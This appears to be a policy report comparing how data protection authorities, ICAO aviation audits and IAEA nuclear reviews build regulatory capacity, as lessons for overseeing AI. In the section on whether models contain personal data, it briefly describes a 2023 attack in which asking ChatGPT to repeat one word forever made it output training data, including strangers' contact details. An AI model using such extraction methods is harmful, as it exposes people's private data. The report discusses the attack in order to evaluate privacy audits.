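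In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Of this, €5.68 million was for mishandling the information campaign that had been one of the nine conditions. OpenAI had bought newspaper advertisements and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer without first agreeing the content with the Garante. A further €9 million was for the failings on legal basis, transparency and age checks, and €320,000 was for not reporting the bug to the Garante. The Garante did not rule on the complaint about false information, the issue most specific to AI, because it passed that complaint to its Irish counterpart.

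On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a civil court, annulled the fine and the rest of the decision because the Garante was no longer the competent authority by the time it issued the decision. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a European headquarters answers mainly to the authority of the country where it is based. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish authority formally recognised on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its penalty proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, but the court held that a case must move to the new lead authority if the change happens at any point before the final decision.

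Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) said the ruling overturned the substance of the decision, but the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law. The phrase "One Fine, Zero Survivors" in the article's title omits the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika.

The court noted that national authorities can still take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, so Italy could probably issue another order like the one of March 2023. But an ordinary final decision about OpenAI would now have to come from Ireland. A developer with no office in the EU has to deal with every national authority separately, though it can avoid this by opening an office in a country of its choice.

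### Italy, South Korea and DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no such office when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. The chatbot was downloaded millions of times within a few days, according to Garante Privacy (2026). Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* reports that the Italian consumer organisation Altroconsumo complained to the Garante, which sent DeepSeek a list of questions on 28 January.

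DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that EU data law did not apply to it and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the authority found that the app was gone, but that the website was still available in Italy and existing users could log in. The Garante took this as proof that DeepSeek was serving people in Italy, and on 30 January ordered it to stop processing their data. It also found that the privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data, that the company kept the data in China, and that it had appointed no EU representative.

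Anyone who disobeys such an order faces criminal penalties, but these are hard to impose on a company with no presence in Italy. The order also covers only the service that DeepSeek's two companies run. DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, so an Italian company can download one and run it on its own servers, with its abilities unchanged and no data sent to China.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) got more cooperation from DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads there on 15 February. Fortune (2025) reported that the commission had recommended the suspension and DeepSeek had accepted. In Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, a commission official said the company had acted voluntarily. The two accounts are consistent, since the commission had not issued an order.

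In April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their consent. One of the four, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had received users' full prompts. DeepSeek said it needed the transfers for security and to improve its interface, but the commission replied that neither purpose required entire prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April according to Korea JoongAng Daily, or 10 March according to Asia Business Daily. It also added an age check and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training.

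The commission's recommendations were not binding, but if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days, Korean law would treat this as equivalent to receiving an official correction order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek had accepted the recommendations in part, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

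Experience may have helped South Korea's commission. In 2024 it spent about five months inspecting six major AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reports that the commission expected to inspect DeepSeek faster as a result. The DeepSeek inspection took about two and a half months. DeepSeek's attitude probably mattered at least as much, because the company admitted shortcomings in South Korea but denied operating in Italy.

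### Brazil and Meta

The Brazilian case concerned training data. In May 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy to let it train its generative AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos and captions. A consumer institute complained, and on 2 July Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' data in this way. The penalty for disobeying was 50,000 reais a day (about $9,000 at the time), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*.

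Meta relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent, unless people's rights outweigh its interest. Lima and Augustini's *O caso ANPD v. Meta* explains why Miriam Wimmer, the ANPD director who wrote the decision, rejected this. Brazilian law does not allow this ground for sensitive data, and photos and posts can reveal someone's religion, politics or sex life. People who had posted years earlier could not have expected a company to train AI on their posts. Meta had also failed to show adequate safeguards for children's data.

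Anyone with a phone could have checked Wimmer's evidence on the right to refuse. A Brazilian Instagram user had to go through eight steps, ending with a form that asked for a reason. European users needed three clicks, and Meta had sent them the link by email and in its apps, while it had not notified Brazilians at all. Even the European version had not satisfied the Irish authority, and Meta had paused its plans in Europe in June.

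Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider, but the authority upheld the order on 10 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. Meta then suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil while the two sides talked, NDTV reported. The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August after approving a compliance plan, according to Digital Policy Alert. Days later, Meta began notifying Brazilians of the training by email and in its apps, and let them refuse it, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data to train* (2024).

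In about two months, Brazilians therefore got roughly the same notice and right of refusal that Meta had offered Europeans. The fine of $9,000 a day cannot have worried Meta much. The company probably gave way because it has a very large business in Brazil and did not want to openly defy a regulator there. A much smaller country would lack that leverage.

### Ireland and Grok

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is their lead authority. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from training Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, on Europeans' public posts. X had turned on this use of posts by default. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made the commitment permanent, and the commission ended the court case.

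Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. In February 2026 it opened another, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had apparently made with Grok and published on X without consent. The European Commission was already investigating such images. In Brazil, ANPD (2026) had examined a complaint in January that a feature on X produced sexualised images visible to any user of the platform.

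Data protection authorities seem to be most effective when they can name something a company should stop doing immediately. The court application against X produced a result in days, whereas the Irish inquiry into training had been open for almost a year when Cross-Border Data Forum counted only one European fine, the one against OpenAI. In Italy, an emergency order against OpenAI worked within a month, but the final decision took 19 months and then failed in court.

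### Whether a model contains personal data

While it was dealing with X, the Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, whether a trained model itself contains personal data. A model's parameters are numbers, and nobody can look up a person in them as in a database, but the model may still be able to repeat a phone number from its training text. If a model contains personal data, a company that merely runs it is processing that data and has legal duties to the people concerned. If it does not, the GDPR still covers the training and users' prompts, but not the model itself. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued that language models do not store personal data.

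In Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024, the Board held that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

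Suppose a developer reports that its testers asked a model 10,000 questions about private individuals and never received a real phone number. To judge this result, an official needs to know which methods the testers tried. The Opinion names several kinds of attack, including membership inference (checking whether a particular person's data was in the training set) and attempts to make a model reproduce its training text. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output long passages of training data, including strangers' contact details. Ordinary questions might never have revealed this, so even 10,000 of them would have been poor evidence that the model would not disclose personal data. The official would also have to decide what "insignificant" means, because the Opinion gives no number.

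The Opinion helps authorities with few specialists. If the developer's documents do not show that the model is anonymous, the authority can find that the company has not proved its claim, without having to extract personal data from the model itself. But someone still has to notice when a long, confident report omits the relevant attacks. A mistake in either direction could be serious, since the measures the Board lists for unlawful training include erasing the model.

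### Staff and technical expertise

European data protection authorities say they are short of people who could regulate AI. For *GDPR in Practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff at the authorities of all 27 member states. Many said they lacked money and staff and struggled to compete with private employers for technical specialists. Complaints from the public also took up time they would otherwise have spent on their own investigations. The European Commission's 2024 review of the GDPR recorded similar concerns but found that most authorities had gained staff since 2020.

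These are the authorities' own accounts, and public bodies rarely tell interviewers that they have enough money. But the authorities' specialist teams are small, which suggests that the complaint is fair. The French authority, one of the largest in Europe, set up an AI department in January 2023 with five people, including lawyers and engineers. The European Data Protection Board keeps a pool of outside experts whom national authorities can call on. These experts can help with a single case, but Cohen and Levinthal's argument about companies suggests that an authority needs some expertise of its own to use them well.

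In September 2025 Brazil's government expanded its data protection authority, the ANPD, turning it into a regulatory agency and providing for 200 specialist posts, to be filled by public examination. Only some of the new specialists are likely to work on AI, because it is one of four enforcement priorities that ANPD staff proposed for 2026 and 2027. The others are children's data, individuals' rights and the government's own use of data.

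Authorities are also learning from one another. On 30 June 2026 South Korea's commission held an online seminar where officials from South Korea, Britain, Brazil, Croatia and Ghana described how they were dealing with AI, according to PIPC (2026). The seminar was for two international working groups with more than 40 participating bodies. It focused on policy, and the commission planned a second session on investigations and enforcement for later in the year. Brazil and Ghana are not in the network of AI safety institutes, so this is one of their few established channels for learning how other governments regulate AI.

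### What data law cannot reach

In the four cases, the authorities examined privacy policies, dates, data transfers and what users could see on a screen, and no case depended on how capable a model was. This was appropriate, because the laws they enforce concern what companies do with information about people. Those laws also leave some of the most serious risks from advanced AI largely outside the authorities' powers.

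| Problem | What a data protection authority can address | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot repeats someone's phone number | The developer's use of the number in training and its failure to block it | Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded |
| A user makes a sexualised image of a real person | The use of that person's likeness and the lack of safeguards | Harmful images of invented people |
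| A fraudster writes mobile-money scams with a chatbot | The fraudster's use of victims' names and numbers | The model's ability to write a convincing message |
| An attacker uses a model to break into a hospital | The hospital's duty to protect patients' records | The model's ability to find and exploit the flaw |
| A model gives advice on making a biological weapon | Usually nothing | The advice |

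Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in software without processing personal data. A data protection authority could have asked Anthropic how it obtained the training data and what it did with users' prompts, but satisfactory answers would not have reduced the model's ability to hack.

An authority might use a privacy violation as grounds to remove a model that it considers dangerous for other reasons. This could work for a while against a hosted chatbot, but it would be an unreliable way to manage the danger. The developer could fix its privacy policy and return with the same model, as OpenAI did in Italy within weeks, and a court might question such a severe penalty for a minor violation.

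### Building AI oversight on data protection authorities

The case for giving data protection authorities a wider role is mostly practical. A country that already has one does not have to spend years creating a new regulator, and the authority's staff know how to question a foreign company, protect confidential documents and defend a decision in court. Many AI systems also process personal data, so a separate AI regulator would often investigate the same product. Congresso em Foco reported that, on the day of the order against Meta, Wimmer argued that the ANPD could supervise AI in Brazil because data protection and AI are so closely related.

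New rules are already moving some data protection authorities toward regulating AI. Once the EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, these authorities will generally supervise such systems in policing, migration and justice. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board recommended that governments consider having them supervise other high-risk systems as well. In Brazil, two decrees of May 2026 gave the data protection authority, the ANPD, new regulatory and enforcement powers over internet services (ANPD, *Nota Informativa 3*, 2026). The ANPD also monitors companies that offer AI applications, as part of an effort to protect victims in cases involving intimate images (ANPD, *Nota Informativa 4*, 2026).

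This kind of work suits a privacy regulator. A system that helps police identify suspects or undresses people in photographs harms identifiable individuals through information about them. The regulator can hear their complaints and order a remedy.

Opponents worry that the mandate will expand to questions a privacy regulator was never designed to decide, and that the regulator will see every AI problem as a privacy problem. The OpenAI fine lends this some support. OpenAI had released a new technology to 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, yet the Garante gave surprising weight to an unsatisfactory publicity campaign. The Garante was enforcing its own order, as regulators must, but a poor publicity campaign is far from the most serious risk from AI. A government may also conclude that it has dealt with AI because its privacy regulator has an AI team, even though that team lacks both the power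 and the skills to test a model for dangerous abilities.

A legislature could widen a data protection authority's mandate and pay for testers. The authority already has investigators and lawyers, but it would have to hire people who can test models for hacking or weapons skills from the same small pool as other employers. The testers might be more useful in a cybersecurity agency, which already employs people who understand attacks and can handle secret information.

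Italy's AI law of September 2025 named the national digital agency and the national cybersecurity agency as the country's AI authorities. It left personal data to the Garante, the privacy regulator that had been the first to act against ChatGPT. This division creates a risk that each office will wait for another to act, but it assigns questions about hacking to the cybersecurity agency, which may have the expertise to understand the answers.

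## Aviation: how ICAO audits states with weak safety regulators

Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, has run audits to check whether each country's aviation regulator has the laws, staff and procedures to do its job. Most members build no airliners, and some oversee only a few aircraft, but other countries rely on each of them to supervise its own airlines properly.

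This reliance comes from Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. It requires states to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that another state issues for aircraft on its register, provided the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. A country therefore doesn't have to certify every foreign aircraft that lands there. But if officials in one country approve an airline's aircraft and pilots without checking them properly, they also endanger passengers and people on the ground in other countries, whose governments cannot tell from a certificate how careful the check was.

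ICAO started the audits after accidents became more frequent in the late 1980s and 1990s, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Air traffic was growing, so ICAO expected the number of accidents to keep rising.

### From a question to a score

The auditors assess governments rather than airlines. They look for eight "critical elements" of a safety oversight system. A state has to set up the first five and then use them to carry out the last three.

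| Critical element | What a state needs | Average score, 2014 | Average score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules in line with ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. Organisation | An authority with enough staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | Minimum qualifications and regular training | 48.5% | 63.2% |
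| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks on people and companies before they start work | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections of licence and certificate holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolving safety issues | Timely action on faults, including penalties | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The audit covers eight areas: aviation law, the organisation of the authority, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes. In each area, auditors work through a standard list of "protocol questions", each testing one critical element. The 2020 edition had 790 questions, and a newer edition came into use in July 2025.

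ICAO chooses which states to audit each year based on their past results, the amount of flying they oversee and their progress in fixing earlier problems. States have signed an agreement to take part, whereas a nuclear regulator has to invite its peer reviewers. Before the visit, the state sends information through an online system. The auditors then question officials, examine documents and visit some of the companies the state's aviation authority supervises. Thailand's full audit in 2025 took 13 days.

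The state has to prove that it complies. If the auditors cannot get enough evidence, they issue a "finding" and mark the question as not satisfactory. The state then submits a corrective action plan, carries it out and uploads evidence. ICAO closes the finding only after verifying that evidence. It can check a new law or manual from its headquarters, but it usually has to send a team to see whether inspectors are using the manual. ICAO identified 2,862 findings and closed 985 in 2025, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026).

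The result is a score called effective implementation:

Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose a state faces 790 questions, but 90 do not apply to it, for example because no company there designs or builds aircraft. If the auditors mark 455 of the other 700 as satisfactory, the state scores 455 ÷ 700 = 65%. If it then corrects 35 findings, its score rises to 490 ÷ 700 = 70%.

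Every question counts equally, so the state could gain those five points by rewriting 35 documents or by starting 35 kinds of inspection that it had neglected. ICAO therefore also calculates one score for the last three elements and another for "priority" questions, which have the greatest effect on flight safety. A state with a low priority score needs to act urgently, even if its overall score is respectable.

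### Where states score lowest

ICAO reported in July 2026 that the global average reached 69% in 2025. Progress has been slow, with the average across 159 states rising from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Individual states differ far more. South Africa scored a preliminary 95.12% in April 2026, according to the law firm Deneys, while Thailand scored about a third of that in 2015. ICAO (2026) told a regional meeting in Bangkok that aerodrome scores in Asia and the Pacific range from 0.93% in Micronesia to 100% in Singapore.

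States score lowest on resolving safety issues, on surveillance and on qualified staff. The gap between law and enforcement is especially wide in West and Central Africa, which averages 82.6% for legislation, close to Europe's 84.5%, but only 35.7% for resolving safety issues, compared with Europe's 70.5%. A government can copy most of an aviation law from another country, but to enforce the law it needs inspectors who can spot a fault and an authority willing to ground an airline that ignores the fault.

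Qualified staff was the element that improved most after 2014, but it started very low. ICAO says the main obstacle to effective oversight is the difficulty of getting enough staff. In 45% of states, the government does not ensure that its aviation or accident investigation authority can recruit and keep enough qualified people, and airlines and even other public bodies often pay more. Over 55% of states have not fully carried out training plans for the staff who oversee aircraft operations.

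The shortage also lowers scores for other elements. Half of ICAO's members lack an effective process for approving training courses for pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, mainly because they have too few inspectors able to review the courses. Accident investigation has the lowest average score of the eight areas, at 56.1%. Only 44% of states have an independent investigation authority. In the others, investigators may report to the regulator whose mistakes they should be examining.

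Some scores are very old. South Korea's 98.25% for aerodromes dates from 2008 and Micronesia's 0.93% from 2010, so either may be out of date. ICAO scheduled a new audit of South Korea for December 2026. States can also ask for a delay, and seven audit activities were postponed in 2025. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over the programme in 2026, sees a need to explore time limits on old results, but ICAO has not decided to introduce them.

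### What a Significant Safety Concern triggers

A low score has no automatic consequences. ICAO issues a separate warning, called a Significant Safety Concern, when a state lets an airline, airport or other certificate holder operate without meeting minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. It may also issue one if a state fails to answer a mandatory request for information. ICAO explains on its website that the warning concerns the government's supervision and does not prove that any particular airline is unsafe.

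ICAO sends the technical details to the state and to all other members, and the state must report regularly on its progress. ICAO cannot ground the state's airlines itself. Each other government decides whether to restrict their flights, inspect their visiting aircraft more often or do nothing.

These warnings are uncommon. ICAO issued one in 2025 and carried out 15 safety audits that year, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*. In August 2026, ATCNews' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* reported that Zimbabwe had resolved a concern about its air navigation services.

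Governments have always been able to learn more from the audits than passengers can. By mid-2008, every ICAO member state had agreed to publish its results, but each chose how much to reveal, from a one-page chart to the full report (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). Authorised officials in other countries could read the full report.

### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

ICAO audited Thailand's Department of Civil Aviation in January 2015. The country scored 33.53%, and the auditors identified 33 Significant Safety Concerns, according to Asian Aviation's *CAAT* (2025). Most were about how the department certified airlines. The Jakarta Post (2015) reported that ICAO told other governments on 20 March, and that Japan blocked new flights from Thailand before ICAO had announced anything publicly. South Korea soon imposed its own limits.

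Airlines could continue their existing flights to both countries if they used the same types of aircraft, according to the Bangkok Post. The limits hurt newer airlines most, because they were trying to expand. Thai AirAsia X, NokScoot and Asia Atlantic Airlines had to cancel flights, and NokScoot could not open its route to Seoul on 10 May as planned. The disruption affected tens of thousands of Thai travellers. The limits were a rather crude safety measure, since an airline's old routes were not obviously safer than its new ones. But they put pressure on the Thai government while letting most passengers fly.

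On 18 June, ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its website. In the Bangkok Post's *ICAO red flag clips Thailand's wings*, one airline executive said the damage to the country's image might lead more governments to impose restrictions. Before the flag appeared, the research centre SCB EIC had warned that restoring Thailand's safety credentials could take at least four years.

The government replaced the department on 1 October 2015. A new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), took over safety oversight, while separate bodies took over the airports and accident investigation, according to CAAT's *How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017). The regulator then had to recertify the country's international airlines.

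Thailand's new aviation authority relied heavily on foreign experts. In 2016 it appointed CAA International, the advisory arm of the British regulator, as its partner for recertification, according to CAAT (2017). Japan's regulator helped improve its auditing methods, and France's helped train its inspectors. Even so, almost 17 months passed before it certified its first airline, Bangkok Airways, on 27 February 2017. Thai Airways, the national carrier, became the third in May.

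Airlines without a new certificate had to stop flying abroad on 1 September 2017. Nine airlines had one by then. An ICAO team checked the corrections from 20 to 27 September and visited two of the airlines. According to CAAT, ICAO removed the flag on 6 October, just over two years and three months after posting it. Bangkok Post's *Prayut* reports that shares in Thai Airways rose nearly 8% on the news before falling back slightly, which gives some idea of what the restrictions had cost.

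| Date | Thailand's score | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 33.53% | First audit in this series |
| September 2017 | 41.11% | Thailand had resolved the 33 concerns |
| May 2019 | 65.83% | It had corrected most other findings |
| September 2021 | 66.08% | ICAO had checked accident investigation |
| January 2022 | 61.60% | ICAO had revised its questions |
| August–September 2025 | 88.03% | New full audit |

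Thailand's score was still only 41.11% when ICAO lifted the flag. The decision meant that Thailand had dealt with the urgent problems, but most of the work of building a good regulator came later. The scores in the table are not fully comparable over time, since Thailand lost more than four points in January 2022 because ICAO had changed the questions. In 2019, a shortage of accident investigation experts at ICAO delayed part of the assessment, although ICAO expects states to employ such experts themselves.

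### American and European restrictions

The United States and the EU run their own checks on foreign aviation, and the results have direct commercial consequences. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign regulators since 1992. Its assessments cover countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to fly there, or sell seats on flights jointly with American airlines.

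| Scheme | Who receives the verdict | What follows from a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO audit | A state's oversight system | A low score or a warning; other governments decide what to do |
| American rating | A state's regulator, in Category 1 or 2 | In Category 2, the state's airlines cannot add routes to the United States, and American airlines cannot sell tickets on their flights under their own names |
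| EU air safety list | An airline, or all airlines that a state oversees | A ban on flying to, from or within the EU, or limits on which aircraft may do so |

The American rating treats all of a country's airlines alike, so a well-run airline suffers if its regulator is weak. The EU can be more selective. It banned every Indonesian airline in 2007 but let the national carrier, Garuda, return in 2009, while most of the others waited longer. A good airline can therefore return before its government has finished its reforms, but the EU has to judge airlines as well as regulators.

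The FAA downgraded Thailand in 2015, but the EU decided that December not to ban Thai airlines. When ICAO lifted its red flag two years later, the head of CAAT expected to hear from the Americans in the first quarter of 2018, according to The Nation's *ICAO's lifting of red flag a significant turning point for Thailand*. Thailand did not regain Category 1 until April 2025, more than nine years after losing it. Thai airlines could then operate direct flights to the United States again, according to Thailand.go.th's *Thailand's Aviation Authority Achieves Major Milestones in 2025*. Thai Airways had ended its last American route in October 2015, before the downgrade, so Thailand probably had less reason to hurry than it did over flights to Japan and South Korea.

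These schemes work because airlines want to serve rich markets, whose governments can refuse them entry. A small country can refuse foreign airlines too, but it would have little influence over a large country's regulator and might lose flights it badly needs. The poorest states are therefore mostly the ones being rated.

### Sharing inspectors between countries

Small states can share inspectors through regional safety oversight organisations. Suppose six countries each need a specialist in aircraft maintenance for two months a year. None can justify a full-time post, and someone who did the work so rarely would struggle to stay competent. Together they can employ one specialist all year, who sees more aircraft and can earn a better salary.

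Such organisations exist in the Pacific, Central America, East Africa and West Africa, among other places. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is much larger and issues many approvals itself. Most of the others mainly advise and inspect, while national authorities issue the certificates.

A state that delegates oversight work to a regional body remains responsible for safety. ICAO points out that the state needs enough staff of its own to deal with that body and process the information it provides. If a visiting inspector reports that an airline has skipped maintenance checks, somebody in the national authority has to understand how serious this is and, if necessary, order the airline to stop flying.

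Results in the Pacific suggest that sharing inspectors does not quickly make up for a weak authority. Tonga and Vanuatu share inspectors through the Pacific Aviation Safety Office, but scored only 27.78% and 21.82% for aerodromes after ICAO visits in 2019. Aerodromes are only one of the eight areas ICAO audits, and both countries might have scored lower without the office. Sharing inspectors also cannot update an outdated law or make a government fund enforcement.

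ICAO has also begun to assess the regional organisations, so that governments know how far they can trust them. The assessments are voluntary, and each organisation pays for its own. ICAO completed the first assessment under its revised programme in October 2024, covering the East African body's general arrangements and its work on airworthiness. It planned to assess an organisation of African and Malagasy authorities by the end of 2026.

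### Whether higher scores mean safer flying

In its own analysis, ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents each year from 1975 to 2024 with a projection that applies the lowest fatal accident rate of the years 1975 to 1999 to the growing volume of traffic. The actual number fell while the projected number rose. ICAO concludes that the audits, together with better technology and other safety measures, had a positive effect.

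This comparison is weak evidence that the audits made flying safer, because aircraft, navigation equipment and pilot training also improved over the same period. It also doesn't show whether a state that scores 90% has fewer accidents than one that scores 50%. To find out, researchers would need to compare states with similar traffic, aircraft, terrain and weather, and use scores from before the accidents, since a crash may prompt a government to reform.

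Fatal accidents are now so rare that even a careful study would have difficulty linking them to the quality of a country's regulator. In 2025 there were four on about 38 million commercial flights, or 0.11 per million departures. At that rate, a country with 100,000 departures a year would expect a fatal accident about once every 90 years. If its airlines were ten times as dangerous, it would still expect only one every nine years. A decade without a fatal accident is therefore weak evidence of its regulator's quality.

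ICAO compared states' latest audit results with their previous ones and found that 50 had improved, by an average of 20.76 points, and 39 had got worse, by an average of 15.34. The average gain across all 89 was 4.94 points, which ICAO attributes to the audit programme. But over 40% of the states got worse, so an audit does not guarantee lasting improvement. A higher score shows only that a state has become better at satisfying auditors, which may not make flying safer.

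Critics argue that the audits reward paperwork, and Thailand's preparations for its 2025 audit make this a reasonable worry. According to CAAT's *Thailand's Experience in Preparing for and Undergoing the ICAO USOAP CMA Audit* (2026), the authority made a folder of evidence for each protocol question, with the relevant passages highlighted and translated into English. It also held mock interviews and set up a command centre. It advised other states to consider limiting who attends visits to companies. A state with an equally good regulator but fewer English speakers might well have scored lower.

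Still, preparation cannot explain all of Thailand's improvement, because over ten years the country also rewrote its laws, trained inspectors and recertified its airlines. The audit questions are public so that states can learn what the standards require. West and Central Africa's results also show that auditors can distinguish good laws from good enforcement. If the audits measured only paperwork, states with good laws would probably do well on enforcement too.

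ICAO takes the criticism seriously. Its *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* includes an expert group's recommendation to revise the questions so that they better reflect what states can actually do and take less administrative work. In 2026, ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to apply a new set of questions about companies' safety management. The course used case studies to teach them to distinguish a process that exists on paper from one that people follow.

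### A proposal to certify countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar system for AI. An International AI Organization would check whether each country's oversight met international standards and certify countries rather than individual companies or models. Members would refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The proposal draws on ICAO and on similar bodies for shipping and for combating money laundering.

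The proposal would spare a small country from testing every foreign model, much as Article 33 spares it from certifying every foreign aircraft. But ICAO's auditors measure regulators against detailed standards that states had spent half a century developing before the audits began. Governments have not agreed on comparable standards for AI, so the proposed organisation would have to write many of its audit questions before anyone knew what regulators should be required to do.

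Enforcement would also be harder. Japan could turn away new flights from Thailand with little harm to itself, and Thailand badly wanted them allowed again. If the United States failed an AI audit, other members would have to give up products that their companies and hospitals use every day, and many would probably look for a reason not to.

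## Nuclear power: how newcomer countries build a regulator

A country that buys its first nuclear power plant from abroad has to decide for itself whether the plant is safe to build and run. No other government can license a reactor on its territory, whereas in aviation governments accept each other's certificates. So even with no experience of nuclear power, the country needs a regulator that can judge a reactor before construction starts.

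Two recent newcomers staffed their regulators very differently. The United Arab Emirates' regulator had about 110 employees when it received its first application to build a reactor in 2010. Bangladesh's regulator had 30 technical staff in 2019, two years after the country licensed construction of a large Russian reactor. Nuclear plants in both countries have since produced electricity.

### Three phases and nineteen issues

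The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published advice for newcomer countries, called the Milestones approach, since 2007. The latest edition, *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024), lists 19 issues a country must address, including funding, the electricity grid, radioactive waste, emergency planning and the regulatory framework. In an interview with Nuclear Engineering International, the agency classed 17 of the 19 as "soft" issues, such as laws, economic studies and institutions.

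A country works on all 19 issues in each of three phases.

| Phase | Average length | What the country does | What its regulator should have by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Considering nuclear power | 1–3 years | Studies the 19 issues and decides whether to go ahead | A plan, and candidates for its senior posts |
| 2. Preparing | 3–7 years | Passes a nuclear law and gets ready to negotiate with suppliers | Legal independence, a licensing system, and enough staff to approve a site and review a design |
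| 3. Building | 7–10 years | Signs a contract, then builds and tests the plant | Inspectors and rules for a working plant |

The lengths come from SSG-16, an IAEA safety guide that recommends 197 actions for the three phases, 15 of them on the regulatory framework. The agency expects the whole process to take at least 10 to 15 years.

The regulator often falls behind the rest of the programme. The IAEA's *Experiences of Member States in Building a Regulatory Framework* records that review missions keep finding regulators with too few competent staff, too little money or independence, or no means of hiring outside experts. Ministers have less incentive to strengthen the regulator than to build the plant, because they want electricity and the most visible thing a regulator can do before the plant is running is delay it.

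SSG-16 advises a new regulator to choose early between two styles of regulation. The regulator can write detailed rules, which takes a lot of staff time but makes clear what an operator has to do. Or it can set safety goals and let the operator decide how to meet them, which requires fewer rules but better experts, because the regulator has to judge whether the operator's solution works. A regulator with few specialists might choose the second style because there is less to write, then find that it cannot evaluate what the operator proposes.

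A newcomer can also adopt the rules of the country that sells it the reactor. The supplier already knows them, and the plant's design has already passed review under them. But the buyer then has to keep up with every change the supplier's country makes, and if it later buys a reactor from a different supplier, it may have to reconcile two sets of rules. The IAEA adds that the buyer's regulator must understand the reasons behind the rules, or it cannot evaluate later changes. The IAEA also wants the regulator to have "staff capable of absorbing the knowledge transferred" from other countries, which is very close to what Cohen and Levinthal argued about firms.

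### What the review missions examine

The IAEA sends teams of experts to check how a country is doing. Unlike ICAO's auditors, they give recommendations instead of a score.

One type of mission, the Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review, covers all 19 issues. Jordan hosted the first in 2009. Another type, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, looks at the regulator and the laws behind it. Reviewers examine how the regulator manages itself, issues licences, assesses safety, inspects, punishes violations, writes rules and prepares for emergencies (Nicic, 2016, *The role of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*). An extra module covers countries starting nuclear power. The service carried out 72 missions from 2006 to 2015, including 16 follow-up visits.

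The reviewers are mostly senior regulators from other countries, so they know from experience what a weak inspection programme looks like. But a government can choose whether and when to invite them, and it faces no automatic consequences if it ignores their advice.

### The Emirati regulator

The Emirati government promised an independent regulator in its April 2008 nuclear energy policy and began recruiting before the regulator legally existed. The organisation planning the nuclear programme hired several experienced senior staff and advisers, including the future director general, and they designed the new body. A 2009 law then created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR).

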